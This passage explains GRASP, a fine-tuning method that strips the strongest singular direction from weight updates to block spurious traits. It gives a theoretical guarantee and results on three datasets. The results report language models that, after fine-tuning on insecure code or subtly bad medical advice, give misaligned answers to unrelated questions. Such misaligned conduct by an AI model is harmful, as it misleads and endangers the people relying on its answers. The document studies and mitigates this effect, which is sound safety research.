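2. Find the strongest direction in each update. This is a pair of unit vectors, u and v, from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength.
3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the original model. At each step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along that direction:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

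The original model may already use this direction for legitimate purposes. GRASP leaves that use intact and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it.

The method needs no labels for the unwanted trait, but it assumes that the strongest direction is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove this under three assumptions. The spurious trait must push the weights in the same direction in every example, the real task must spread its effect over many directions, and the spurious push must be much stronger than the task's. With enough data, the match between the direction found and the true one (1 is perfect) is at least

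1 − 2m / (a√r)

where m is the strength of the task's push, a is that of the spurious push and r is the number of directions the task uses. If a is twice m and r is 25, the match is at least 0.8. If the task uses only one direction, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

They tested GRASP on three fine-tuning sets. The first two each teach a narrow harmful task, either writing insecure code or giving subtly bad medical advice. The unwanted effect is misaligned answers to unrelated questions, so the task score measures how well the model learned the harmful task itself.

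| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, normal | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, normal | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Political lean of 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. The tests used only eight questions, with 100 answers to each, so a rate of zero may not hold for other questions. On the political scale, 0 is left and 1 is right. The model scored 0.336 before fine-tuning, and GRASP removed a little over half of the drift from that score. Fine-tuning on this dataset worsened the model's financial answers, which originally scored 1.69, but less so with GRASP.

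GRASP is probably a poor fit for weak shortcuts that a few hard examples teach. If only 2% of the examples push the weights in the spurious direction, their average effect is small, and the strongest direction is more likely to come from the task. Removing that direction would then damage what the user wants the model to learn. Unlike data attribution, GRASP does not identify the examples responsible. Before the second round of fine-tuning, a user can check whether the first singular value is clearly larger than the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise against relying on their theorem without a clear gap, but a gap alone does not prove that the direction is spurious.
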